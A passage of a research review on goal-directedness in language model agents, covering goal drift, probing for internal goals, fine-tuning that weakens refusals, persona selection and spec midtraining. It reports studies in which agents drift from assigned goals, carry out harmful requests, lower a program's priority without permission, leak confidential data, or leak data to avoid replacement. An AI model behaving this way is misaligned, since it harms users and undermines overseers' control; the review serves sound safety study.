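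$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R^*_c] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the model's score on the task, $R_0$ is the score from random choices, $R^*_c$ is the best score possible at the model's ability level $c$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. A model that makes full use of its abilities gets 1, even if those abilities are poor, and a model that does no better than chance gets 0.

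The difficult part is estimating $R^*_c$. Everitt and colleagues do this by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, a model is given three to five blocks of unknown height and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Its measurements have random errors of about 10 per cent, and the researchers tell it in the prompt that repeating them helps. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulate a builder that makes errors as large as the model's in this test and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. If random pairs averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder 18 cm and the model 17 cm, the model's goal-directedness would be 2/3.

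Two other tasks involve arranging blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. One only requires the model to state the arrangement. The other requires it to build the towers while the environment sometimes replaces its action with a random one or inserts a passage from Wikipedia. A fourth task combines measuring, planning and building.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first stage of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then built a poor tower without doing so. The length of the text did not explain the shortfall. Telling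 Gemini 2.0 Flash in the prompt to "really go for it" helped, but did not close the gap.

These models are now far behind the best ones, so the method is more useful than the ranking. A low score fits the step-copying view, since measuring once and then building looks like an ordinary plan. But Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, so a low-scoring model could be weighing the assigned goal against a standing aim of brevity. A high score would not settle the question either, because an agent with a different goal can try just as hard.

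### Looking for the goal inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal state. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal square in grids drawn as text, which ranged from open spaces to mazes. It could see the whole grid and moved one square at a time. It chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids (7 by 7) and 79 per cent on the largest (15 by 15). Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

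When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the usual link between keys and progress in games competed with the goal in the prompt. This is a small example of a model taking a step that is no longer needed, as the step-copying view predicts, although the model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of these runs.

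The researchers used probes to examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a network computes from the text. A probe is a small separate model trained to predict some fact from those numbers, such as where the goal is. If it predicts well on new cases, the activations contain information about that fact.

On 11-by-11 grids, the main probe correctly identified 75.7 per cent of squares as wall, open space, agent or goal. Even on the largest grids, its best estimate of the goal's location was off by less than two squares on average. Another probe used activations from after the model's written reasoning and predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time. Predictions of the first five moves were more accurate using activations from before the reasoning, but were still correct only 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

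Averaged over grid sizes, about 58 per cent of the model's mistaken moves would have been best moves on the map that the probe decoded. Some errors may therefore come from an inaccurate internal map rather than from failing to keep to the goal. However, the true grid accounted for 87 per cent of the model's moves and the decoded map for only 82.5 per cent, so the probe had not recovered all the information the model was using.

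Decoding a goal from a model's activations does not show that the model acts on it. The goal is in the prompt, so the activations will probably contain some information about it whether or not the model uses it. For example, a probe might decode from a clinic agent's activations that some patients have no email address, even if the agent's next step depends only on what usually follows a transfer of records. A flexible probe can also compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

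A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the action changes. Arghal and colleagues copied activations from a run where the goal or the agent was in a different place, which made a different move best. Copying them at one layer changed the model's move in none of 456 runs. Copying them at all layers did change it, but that replaces almost everything the network has computed about the copied text, so the effect can't be attributed to the decoded map or goal specifically. None of their interventions showed that the decoded content drives the model's actions.

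In a follow-up with the same model, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, pushed the activations in a direction associated with a particular move. The model then made that move 3.6 per cent of the time, exactly as often as after a push of the same size in a random direction. Editing the written reasoning worked much better. When the prompt came from one decision and the reasoning from another, the model assigned 60 to 67 per cent probability to the move that the reasoning had originally led to, and only 13 to 17 per cent to the move that had originally followed the prompt. Okcu and colleagues caution that their failed edits do not prove the model does not use the information, since other edits might work.

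Such edits have worked on other networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban through reward. Editing its decoded plan at the last layer made it walk a longer route in 98.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 27.8 per cent for random edits. Kobayashi and colleagues could also steer networks that had only imitated experts, so reward is not essential. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that editing decoded beliefs has a weak but real effect in language models playing strategic games. For GPT-OSS-20B, though, the written text controls the action far better than any internal goal that researchers have located. It is therefore important to know what happens when the text contains a long record of somebody pursuing the wrong goal.

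### Goal drift and inherited drift

The experiments on goal drift started with Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), who put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The prompt set a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the portfolio, while emails and news stories encouraged them to pursue profit instead. All four models drifted in some conditions, though in the hardest condition Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words).

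Agents drifted more when they had to pursue a different goal temporarily and then switch back. Replacing the temporary phase with filler of the same length mostly removed the effect, so distance from the prompt was not the main cause. When the researchers replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of replies replaced. They took this as suggestive evidence that agents match patterns in their own history.

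Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models. They scored drift at each step by how the agent had invested its budget:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

$B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, and $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the competing one. An agent scores 0 if all its money is in the first group and 1 if all of it is in the second.

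All seven newer models showed zero drift over 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations, when their goal was profit and they received messages pressing for lower emissions. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted. Menon and colleagues then gave each newer model the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had it continue the run for ten steps with the profit goal still in the prompt.

In a second handover, GPT-4o-mini had spent 32 steps minimising emissions as a temporary goal and should then have returned to pursuing profit. The newer models took control ten steps after that switch was due. In a third test, with no other agent involved, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the prompt to make low emissions the goal.

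| Model | Continuing a drifted record | Continuing after the 32-step temporary goal | Own record, goal reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to the goal | Reaches zero drift | Adopts the new goal |
| GPT-5-mini | Returns to the goal | Does not reliably reach zero | Adopts the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Usually identifies the goal, pursues it poorly | Does not reliably reach zero | Adopts the new goal |
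| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopts the drift | Does not reliably reach zero | Adopts the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Usually identifies the goal, pursues it poorly | Does not reliably reach zero | Mostly adopts the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Does not reliably return | Does not reliably reach zero | Keeps the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopts the drift | Does not reliably reach zero | Keeps the old goal |

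The "thinking" versions reason in writing before they act. Each condition had only ten runs, and results varied a lot between runs of the same model.

Results also varied by setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent's goal was to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, but it received messages in favor of treating the sickest first. When models continued from a record in which the agent had already drifted from its goal, all except Qwen3-235B largely recovered. Menon and colleagues suspect this is because sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio.

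The emergency room example also shows why a drift score needs interpretation. An agent that put the sickest patients first would count as drifting, even though many people would approve. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers still have no agreed criterion for goal drift, and that distinguishing it from acceptable adaptation is an open problem.

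### Copying the record or taking over the job

The step-copying view predicts inherited drift, because a model that works out from the record what the agent is doing and continues it will continue a mistake as readily as a sound plan. But a person who takes over a colleague's half-finished work might do the same, assuming the colleague knew about some change of policy.

A long record of drifted decisions can outweigh even a clear prompt if a model treats each decision as independent evidence of the goal. Suppose the prompt makes profit 1,000 times as likely as low emissions to be the goal, and each drifted decision is twice as likely if the goal is low emissions as if it is profit. Ten such decisions cancel out the prompt, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Thirty put the odds at about a million to one in favour of low emissions. But the decisions may not be independent, since one colleague with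 one misunderstanding could have made all 30. A sensible successor would reread the instructions or ask. In self-delusion, a model makes a similar mistake with its own steps.

Some of the results are hard to explain as the behavior of a reasonable successor. The thinking versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but still failed to pursue it well, so they had not simply concluded that the policy had changed. A reasonable successor also wouldn't keep writing random strings because a predecessor had. However, Arike and colleagues ran that test on older models, and most of the correlations behind their explanation were not statistically significant.

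Other results look quite human. After the second handover, most models put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the old holdings. A new fund manager might also hesitate to sell a predecessor's whole portfolio. GPT-5-mini did much better at the first handover when told explicitly that the budget included existing holdings, which suggests that ambiguity in the original instruction had contributed to its errors.

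Inherited drift is moderate evidence for the step-copying view of some models, such as Qwen3-235B, and evidence against it for GPT-5.1, which returned to its goal after being given the same record. Menon and colleagues did not give the record to human fund managers, which would be the obvious comparison. Another useful test would be to tell the agent that its predecessor had made mistakes. A person would then discount the record, while a model that was only continuing a pattern might not.

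Copying also doesn't explain drift that runs mainly in one direction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 consecutive requests and a rule to follow throughout, with arguments against the rule in the code comments. When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule increasingly often, and in every run by the ninth request. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it hardly drifted. Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry in two other pairs of values, but Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. Some of the comments read like orders from a compliance department, so part of the drift may be obedience. Still, the asymmetry suggests that these models start the task with standing aims or norms, though the experiment does not show which part of their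 training produced them.

An agent's persistence may also come from its harness. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, built an agent in which ordinary code stored and enforced the plan. Without this code storing the plan, the agent departed from it at essentially every step. This is weak evidence about the model, because the model could no longer see the plan, there were only a few runs, and no version of the agent completed any level of its games. But judging a model by a product built on it requires knowing whether the harness keeps restating the goal.

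### Robots that learned from demonstrations

Robot policies, the networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements, offer a closer test of imitation because they learn largely from recorded demonstrations. *DeRail* (2026) changed the instruction while the robot was moving, for example from picking up a red block to picking up a blue one. One policy, π0.5, completed the new task 90 per cent of the time when the change came at step 10, but only 34 per cent at step 25. On a second set of tasks, its success rate fell from 23 per cent for early changes to under 1 per cent for late ones.

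The robots often kept moving towards the old object. Even after training on the instruction "remain still", a policy tended to grasp an object if its gripper was already close to it. The researchers attribute this to the demonstrations, in which a gripper near an object nearly always grasps it, so the policy has few examples of anything else.

π0.5 still encoded the new instruction. Differences between instructions remained clear in the part of the network that processes language but became much weaker in the part that produces movements. The researchers also recovered much of the lost performance without further training, by computing what the policy would do under competing instructions and pushing its movements away from those. When the instruction changed at steps 15 to 21 in the second set of tasks, this raised the success rate from 5.8 to 54.6 per cent.

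These demonstrations are movements, not written plans with reasons, and a language model learns from far more text about people changing their minds. But plans collected as training data could easily have the same gap if the clinic managers who wrote them never had to change their plans partway through.

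## Testing whether the goals and norms are human-like

Researchers test whether models have human-like goals by letting them choose what to work on and comparing their choices with people's. They test norms by training models on harmless tasks and then asking them to do harmful ones. Tests of persistence do not show whether people would choose an agent's goal or accept how the agent pursues it.

### Free choice of goals

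In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, a player picks one of six potions as the goal, then picks two or four ingredients in order and finds out whether the recipe was right. After 12 practice turns with assigned potions, players choose freely for 144 turns, then take a surprise test on every recipe. Nobody earned anything for learning the recipes, so people who tried to learn all of them did so largely out of interest.

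The models played a text version 50 times each, with the history of earlier turns in the prompt. Four were general-purpose models. The fifth, Centaur, is a model that researchers fine-tuned on records of people taking part in psychology experiments. The averages, in per cent, were:

| Player | Chose the same potion as on the previous turn | Chose an easy, two-ingredient potion | Correct recipes during free choice | Correct recipes in the surprise test |
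|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54 | 61 | 40 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | 62 | 70 | 99 |
| GPT-5 | 93 | 93 | 87 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93 | 62 | 7 | 16 |
| Qwen3 32B | 94 | 88 | 68 | 19 |
| Centaur | 35 | 63 | 26 | 17 |

People tended to learn the recipes gradually and then cycle through the potions in a fixed order, as if rehearsing. GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and brewed it repeatedly, which explains its high score during free choice and its low score in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, the first on the list in every run, usually without finding the recipe.

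People differ, so a model that is far from the average person could still resemble a particular person. To check this, the researchers represented each player's goal choices as a point in a space with one dimension per measure, and calculated the distance to the nearest person. All five models were significantly farther from the nearest person than people were from their own nearest neighbours. That includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was close to the human average on several measures.

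Asking models to reason in writing before each choice improved their potion brewing more than it made them behave like people. GPT-5 got 99 per cent of its recipes right during free choice but repeated its previous potion 98 per cent of the time. Qwen3 32B moved closer to people, repeating itself 69 per cent of the time, while Gemini's repetition rate fell to 30 per cent, below the human rate. Telling models to act like the university students in the original experiment hardly changed GPT-5's behaviour. Gemini went through the full set of potions in a fixed order about ten times per game, compared with twice for people.

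The text format does not seem to explain the differences. When GPT-5.4 played on a web page like the one people used, it repeated its previous potion 84 per cent of the time, whether or not its recipe worked.

Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's repetition as reward hacking, meaning that it exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. But the prompt described the activity as a game and indicated when a flask had filled, so GPT-5 may have taken filling flasks to be its assigned goal. The experiment therefore can't fully separate a model's standing goals from its interpretation of a vague prompt.

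Matching people is also not always desirable. In a second game, players filled fishing nets with one kind of animal and lost their progress if they switched to another, and people persisted too long before switching. Gemini and Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people did, GPT-5 persisted longer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs. Gemini resembled people on all three measures in this game, although its training data may have included the published human results.

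None of this isolates the effect of human-written plans, but there is reason to expect them to teach little about choosing goals, because a plan usually starts after somebody has chosen the goal. In AndroidControl, for example, the goal was part of the model's input. A model could learn from thousands of clinic plans how managers move bookings online without learning why they chose that over hiring another receptionist.

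### Predicting people and sharing their goals

Later stages of training may also make models less like people. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. They gave models the transcript up to each response and measured the probability the models assigned to that response. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, had an average loss of 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21 per cent.

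Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These effects are small but growing. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-trained models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models became better at predicting people. Adding details about the participant, such as age and nationality, made almost no difference.

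Much of what this score measures is unrelated to goals. In one experiment, participants judged whether strings of letters were English words, and one participant rejected "seaplane". A model that expects the right answer loses points on that response, whatever its aims. Reasoning tasks were among those where post-training lowered scores most, probably because it teaches models to answer correctly where people often make mistakes. A high score isn't good evidence of human-like goals either, because a model could predict an honest manager and a dishonest one equally well without sharing the aims of either.

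Centaur shows that a model can get better at predicting people's choices without acting like them. Binz and colleagues found that training on human choices improved its predictions by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not seen before. Yet in the potion game it switched goals far more often than people did and learned few recipes. One likely reason is that in Psych-201 Centaur makes every prediction from a real person's history, whereas in the game it had to continue from its own earlier choices, including its mistakes. It also often named unavailable options and had to try again, so some of its odd behaviour may simply be unreliability.

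### Task skill without the norms

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested whether models keep their norms when they learn to do tasks. They fine-tuned models on demonstrations of harmless web and coding tasks, but don't say whether people or models wrote the demonstrations. They then tested the web agents on mock websites with 63 harmful requests, such as buying illegal goods or posting abuse.

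| Model | Ordinary web tasks completed | Harmful requests carried out, of 63 | Harmful requests refused, of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 15 → 39 | 20 → 5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 17 → 34 | 2 → 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 9 → 36 | 2 → 8 |

All three models became better at ordinary tasks and carried out more harmful ones. One agent uploaded a file of sensitive medical information to a site that displayed a warning against sharing private data. The larger Gemini-2.0-flash showed the same pattern in coding, where its success on ordinary tasks rose from 51 to 84 per cent and the share of harmful tasks it carried out rose from 50 to 78 per cent.

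The rise in harmful actions in the table has two different causes, though. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B refused only two harmful requests and failed at most of the others. It refused more of them afterwards, so its rise in harmful actions comes from greater skill rather than a weaker norm. Llama-3.1-8B is a clearer case of norm loss, because it stopped refusing most of the requests it had refused before.

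The norm had not disappeared from Llama entirely. Before fine-tuning, all its refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot", but fine-tuning made it much more likely to begin with an action. When Hahm and colleagues forced the fine-tuned model to start its replies with "I can't", it refused every harmful web request, although its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4 to 10.3 per cent. A probe of its activations still responded strongly to phrases such as "hacking tools". The model apparently still detected that a request was harmful but no longer acted on it.

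Imitation training can produce this result even if the people giving the demonstrations are scrupulous. Records of harmless tasks contain no refusals because nobody had a reason to refuse. For example, a clinic manager may be unwilling to lie to patients, but if nobody proposed lying, the manager's plan won't show this. The plan therefore doesn't teach the model what to do when a user asks it to lie.

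Procedures in a prompt can weaken a model's norms without further training. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) added harmless step-by-step procedures to the prompts of five models. One agent refused to microwave a phone when it had no procedure, but when given one, it noted the danger and then put the phone in the microwave and switched it on. Procedures curated by experts raised accuracy on ordinary tasks by 8.7 percentage points and the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action by 12.7 points. In one of the models, removing the steps but keeping the descriptions reduced unsafe actions by 8 to 19 points, depending on the benchmark.

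Access to tools alone may have some effect. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text refused fewer harmful requests when they could use tools. Claude Opus 4.6, which was the best at refusing without tools, had a failure rate of 13.6 per cent without them and 18.1 per cent with them.

However, models can keep norms through later training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied legitimate requests that carry hidden risks, such as an instruction to increase a patient's medication without stating the dose. The four models initially tended to act at once instead of checking. Plaut trained them to prefer safer trajectories, then more helpful ones. They kept 84 per cent of their safety gains, measured against models trained only for helpfulness. But Plaut trained the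 models on comparisons between better and worse trajectories, which can directly penalise a reckless step, while imitating harmless plans does not.

### Traits that come from the writer

Norms might also pass to a model less directly, through many small choices spread across a trajectory. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, found that some traits seem to spread this way. Dixit had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 trajectories in which an agent does an ordinary job but harms something else along the way. In one, an agent analysing students' work finds that a printer-monitoring program is using the processor, and lowers the program's priority without permission. Gemini then removed the harmful steps to make a filtered version of the dataset.

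For comparison, Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote a set of trajectories that were harmless from the start. Dixit fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the different datasets and ran each copy 1,000 times through a scenario from Anthropic in which an agent can leak confidential information.

| Training data | Source of the trajectories | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 4.6% |
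| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | Made outside Dixit's project | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful steps removed | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.6% |
| Harmful steps included | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference, while writing harmless trajectories from the start reduced leaks by more than nine points. Dixit infers that the instruction to write harmful behaviour affected whole trajectories, not just the harmful steps. Harmless trajectories written by Gemini led to somewhat more leaks than those Claude wrote for the same tasks.

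A difference in the available tools may explain part of the effect more simply. The prompt for writing harmful trajectories called for tools that monitor resources, and the prompt for filtering them required Gemini to leave the opening message, which listed the tools, unchanged. So the filtered trajectories probably still gave the agent tools that the harmless ones did not. Dixit found nothing suspicious in the tool names and suggests replacing them with random synonyms to test whether the wording or the order of the steps transmits the trait.

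The effect was also narrow. Blackmail stayed below 3 per cent in every version, and none of the models schemed in a separate set of tests. The leaking results come from one base model and one prompt.

These findings support part of the anchoring view, because they suggest that training on steps can pass on more than the steps themselves. But what is passed on depends on who or what produced the trajectory. Dixit also cites earlier work in which a model passed on a trait through unrelated number sequences, and work in which traits survived a paraphrase of the whole dataset. If developers ask a model to turn a conscientious manager's plan into tool calls, an agent trained on the result may pick up that model's habits along with the manager's order of steps.

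No person wrote the trajectories that Dixit generated, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on a conscientious person's plans would make a model conscientious. Dixit also deliberately left out written reasoning, although a prompt in the appendix includes an instruction to comment briefly on each tool call. Training on reasons as well as steps might pass on norms more reliably than training on steps alone.

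### How human-like safe motives need to be

A model that chooses potions differently from any person is not necessarily dangerous. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien motives can be safe if it rejects harmful options in the situations it actually meets. He is replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AIs with strange drives that will lead to catastrophe once the AIs are powerful enough.

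Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs will have strange drives. He also accepts that an AI that reshaped the whole future around slightly wrong values would leave almost nothing people value. He thinks developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions safely, and that the most important trait in such an AI is a disposition to reject certain actions, such as lying or resisting shutdown, whatever they might achieve.

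He compares this to recognising cats in photographs. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, yet they are reliable enough for many uses. A flaw in a classifier's concept of a cat matters much more if somebody uses the classifier to generate the most cat-like image possible, because searching for an extreme tends to find the flaw. Rejecting a lie is more like sorting photographs than like this kind of search.

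Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. At the clinic, schmonesty might mean never telling patients anything they could later find to be false. An agent with this motive would tell patients truthfully that the phone line was still open, but it might lie about why their appointments had moved if they had no way of learning the real reason. Whether the agent is safe depends on whether such cases come up and how much harm a lie would do.

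Even an agent with a fully human concept of honesty could refuse to lie but still empty the phone line by making callers wait longer. Carlsmith considers this kind of workaround one of the main obstacles to building safe agents, whether their motives are human-like or alien. The agent must also give honesty enough weight to override the task when the two conflict, but not so much that it becomes useless.

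By this standard, the failures Hahm and colleagues found are more worrying than the results of the potion game, because their agents carried out harmful requests that a deployed agent could easily receive. Human-likeness still has some safety value. Carlsmith concedes that people will find it harder to predict how an alien motive applies in a new situation, so developers have less idea which situations to test. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to restrain AIs smarter than people, and thinks developers who must do so should quickly change approach.

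## Finding out which part of training supplied the goal

A clinic agent that keeps the phone line open for patients without internet access may have learned that aim from managers' plans. Or it may have already learned it from the large amount of human writing in its pre-training data. A third possible source is character training, the part of post-training that teaches an assistant the personality and values its developers want. The agent would behave the same way in all three cases. But if the aim came from pre-training, a developer who credits the plans might use them to train another model and wrongly expect it to have the same aim.

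### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training supplies most of the material. They hold, as Andreas and Hubinger et al. did earlier, that a network learns to simulate many of the people, real and fictional, in its pre-training data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, which largely determines how the finished product behaves.

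The model predicts that training on a response to a prompt makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response. This has a fairly clear implication for task decompositions, although Marks and colleagues don't discuss them. A plan that keeps the phone line open "so that patients without internet can still call" is more typical of a conscientious manager than a careless one, so training on it should make the Assistant more conscientious, even on tasks unrelated to clinics. Training on a plan that lists only steps any manager would take should hardly change the Assistant's character. If this is right, training on plans selects among aims that pre-training has already supplied.

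Much of the evidence for the model comes from training that generalizes in unexpected ways. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also start expressing a wish to harm people, which makes sense if the training suggests a malicious character. The effect largely disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it then suggests only obedience. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, and Claude continued by giving the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, which is a stock one in stories about AI takeover. They also cite *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pre-training data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones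 made it behave better.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to being evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. They used OLMo-3-7B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training, and could extract such directions after just 0.22 per cent of pre-training. Pushing the finished assistant's activations along these early directions still made it show the traits, so post-training had evidently kept these representations rather than building new ones. However, a trait like rudeness can show in a single sentence, so this result does not tell us whether pre-training also supplies aims that persist through a long task.

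In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) used a hidden prompt to tell an assistant that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully for now. He then filtered out any of its answers to everyday dilemmas that looked wrong. He compared the probability a base model assigned to the answers after a description of a secretly harmful assistant with the probability it assigned after a neutral description. With 30 answers from each source, this comparison ranked the harmful source higher about 94 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1, asked directly which assistant had written each answer, was right about half the time. The base model must therefore already have learned something about how such a character writes.

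Other findings fit less well. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's side of a conversation, in which the user tosses a coin to choose between a dice problem and a program for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote that the coin landed heads, which meant the dice problem, 88 per cent of the time, and tails 1 per cent of the time. The base model usually gave both about the same probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice, so the finished network is not purely a simulator of separate characters. Post-training also creates some internal features that the base model lacks, and small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have learned the skill from scratch.

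The potion game is also hard to explain with the model, because GPT-5 chose goals unlike those of any person who played. Marks and colleagues attribute several strange behaviours, such as giving contradictory answers about simple sums, to a network's failed attempts to portray a human-like character. That may be true, but the same explanation could cover almost any strange behaviour, which makes the model hard to refute. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the model is, and the essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes it as an incomplete account of both present and future AI.

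A model could also have an aim that belongs to none of its personas. Marks and colleagues describe a simple mechanism, a "router", that switches between personas according to which one keeps the user engaged. None of the personas needs to want engagement. A clinic agent might similarly switch between a patient clerk and a brusque one, depending on which ends calls sooner, and so work towards keeping the phone line free even though neither clerk has that aim. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of post-training will give such mechanisms more opportunity to form.

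### Identical demonstrations, different values

If pre-training supplies the characters, what a model learned earlier should affect what it learns from later demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by adding a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. In this stage, they trained a model on many synthetic documents discussing a Model Spec, which is a developer's description of how its models should behave. They then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of the behaviour the spec calls for.

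Li and colleagues' simplest experiment used chats in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. Someone with these preferences might value things that are cheap and easy to get, or might favour American products. They wrote one spec for each explanation and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec. They then trained both copies on the same cheese chats.

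The copies generalised differently. The one trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the one trained on the America documents expressed more pro-American views on economics and culture. The documents had less effect without the cheese chats. This closely resembles the clinic's problem, in which the same five steps could serve patients or cut costs. The result suggests that the purpose a model takes from demonstrations can depend on what it learned before seeing them.

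Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment, a set of tests in which a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by, for example, leaking company data. Their spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations without tools. This training reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 68 to 5 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Demonstrations with written reasoning but no spec documents reduced the rates only to 48 and 14 per cent, respectively. With enough demonstrations, however, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

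Explaining the rules in the spec also helped. Li and colleagues compared a spec of five bare rules with two expanded versions, one that explained the values behind each rule and one that added subrules. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B twisted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20 per cent of cases. Subrules reduced this to 12 per cent and explanations to 2 per cent.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked these results. They closely reproduced the ones on agentic misalignment, measuring rates of 3 and 11 per cent in the released models. The cheese result held up less well. If documents about America make a model more pro-American whether or not it sees any cheese chats, they have not changed what it learns from the chats. Let $T$ be the strength of a value, with $D$ for training on the documents and $C$ for training on the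 cheese chats. The effect of interest is what the combination adds:

$$I = T(D, C) - T(\text{no } D, C) - T(D, \text{no } C) + T(\text{neither})$$

Suppose a model endorses pro-American statements 50 per cent of the time with neither kind of training, 55 per cent with the chats alone, 65 per cent with the documents alone and 80 per cent with both. Then $I$ is $80 - 55 - 65 + 50$, or 10 points. Baines and colleagues calculated $I$ for two values in each of six models. It was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one and indistinguishable from zero in the other five. They trained each version only once and had to reconstruct some of the materials, so their results may understate the effect. Still, the cheese experiment shows only that earlier documents can determine which value a model takes from demonstrations, not that they reliably do.

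Baines and colleagues also found that a few examples can undo the effect. They invented a shipping business in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to voyages, either by a charter of fairness rules or by lowest price. After training GLM-4.5-Air on documents about the charter, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest. When the two later differed, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the lowest price cut this to 13 per cent.

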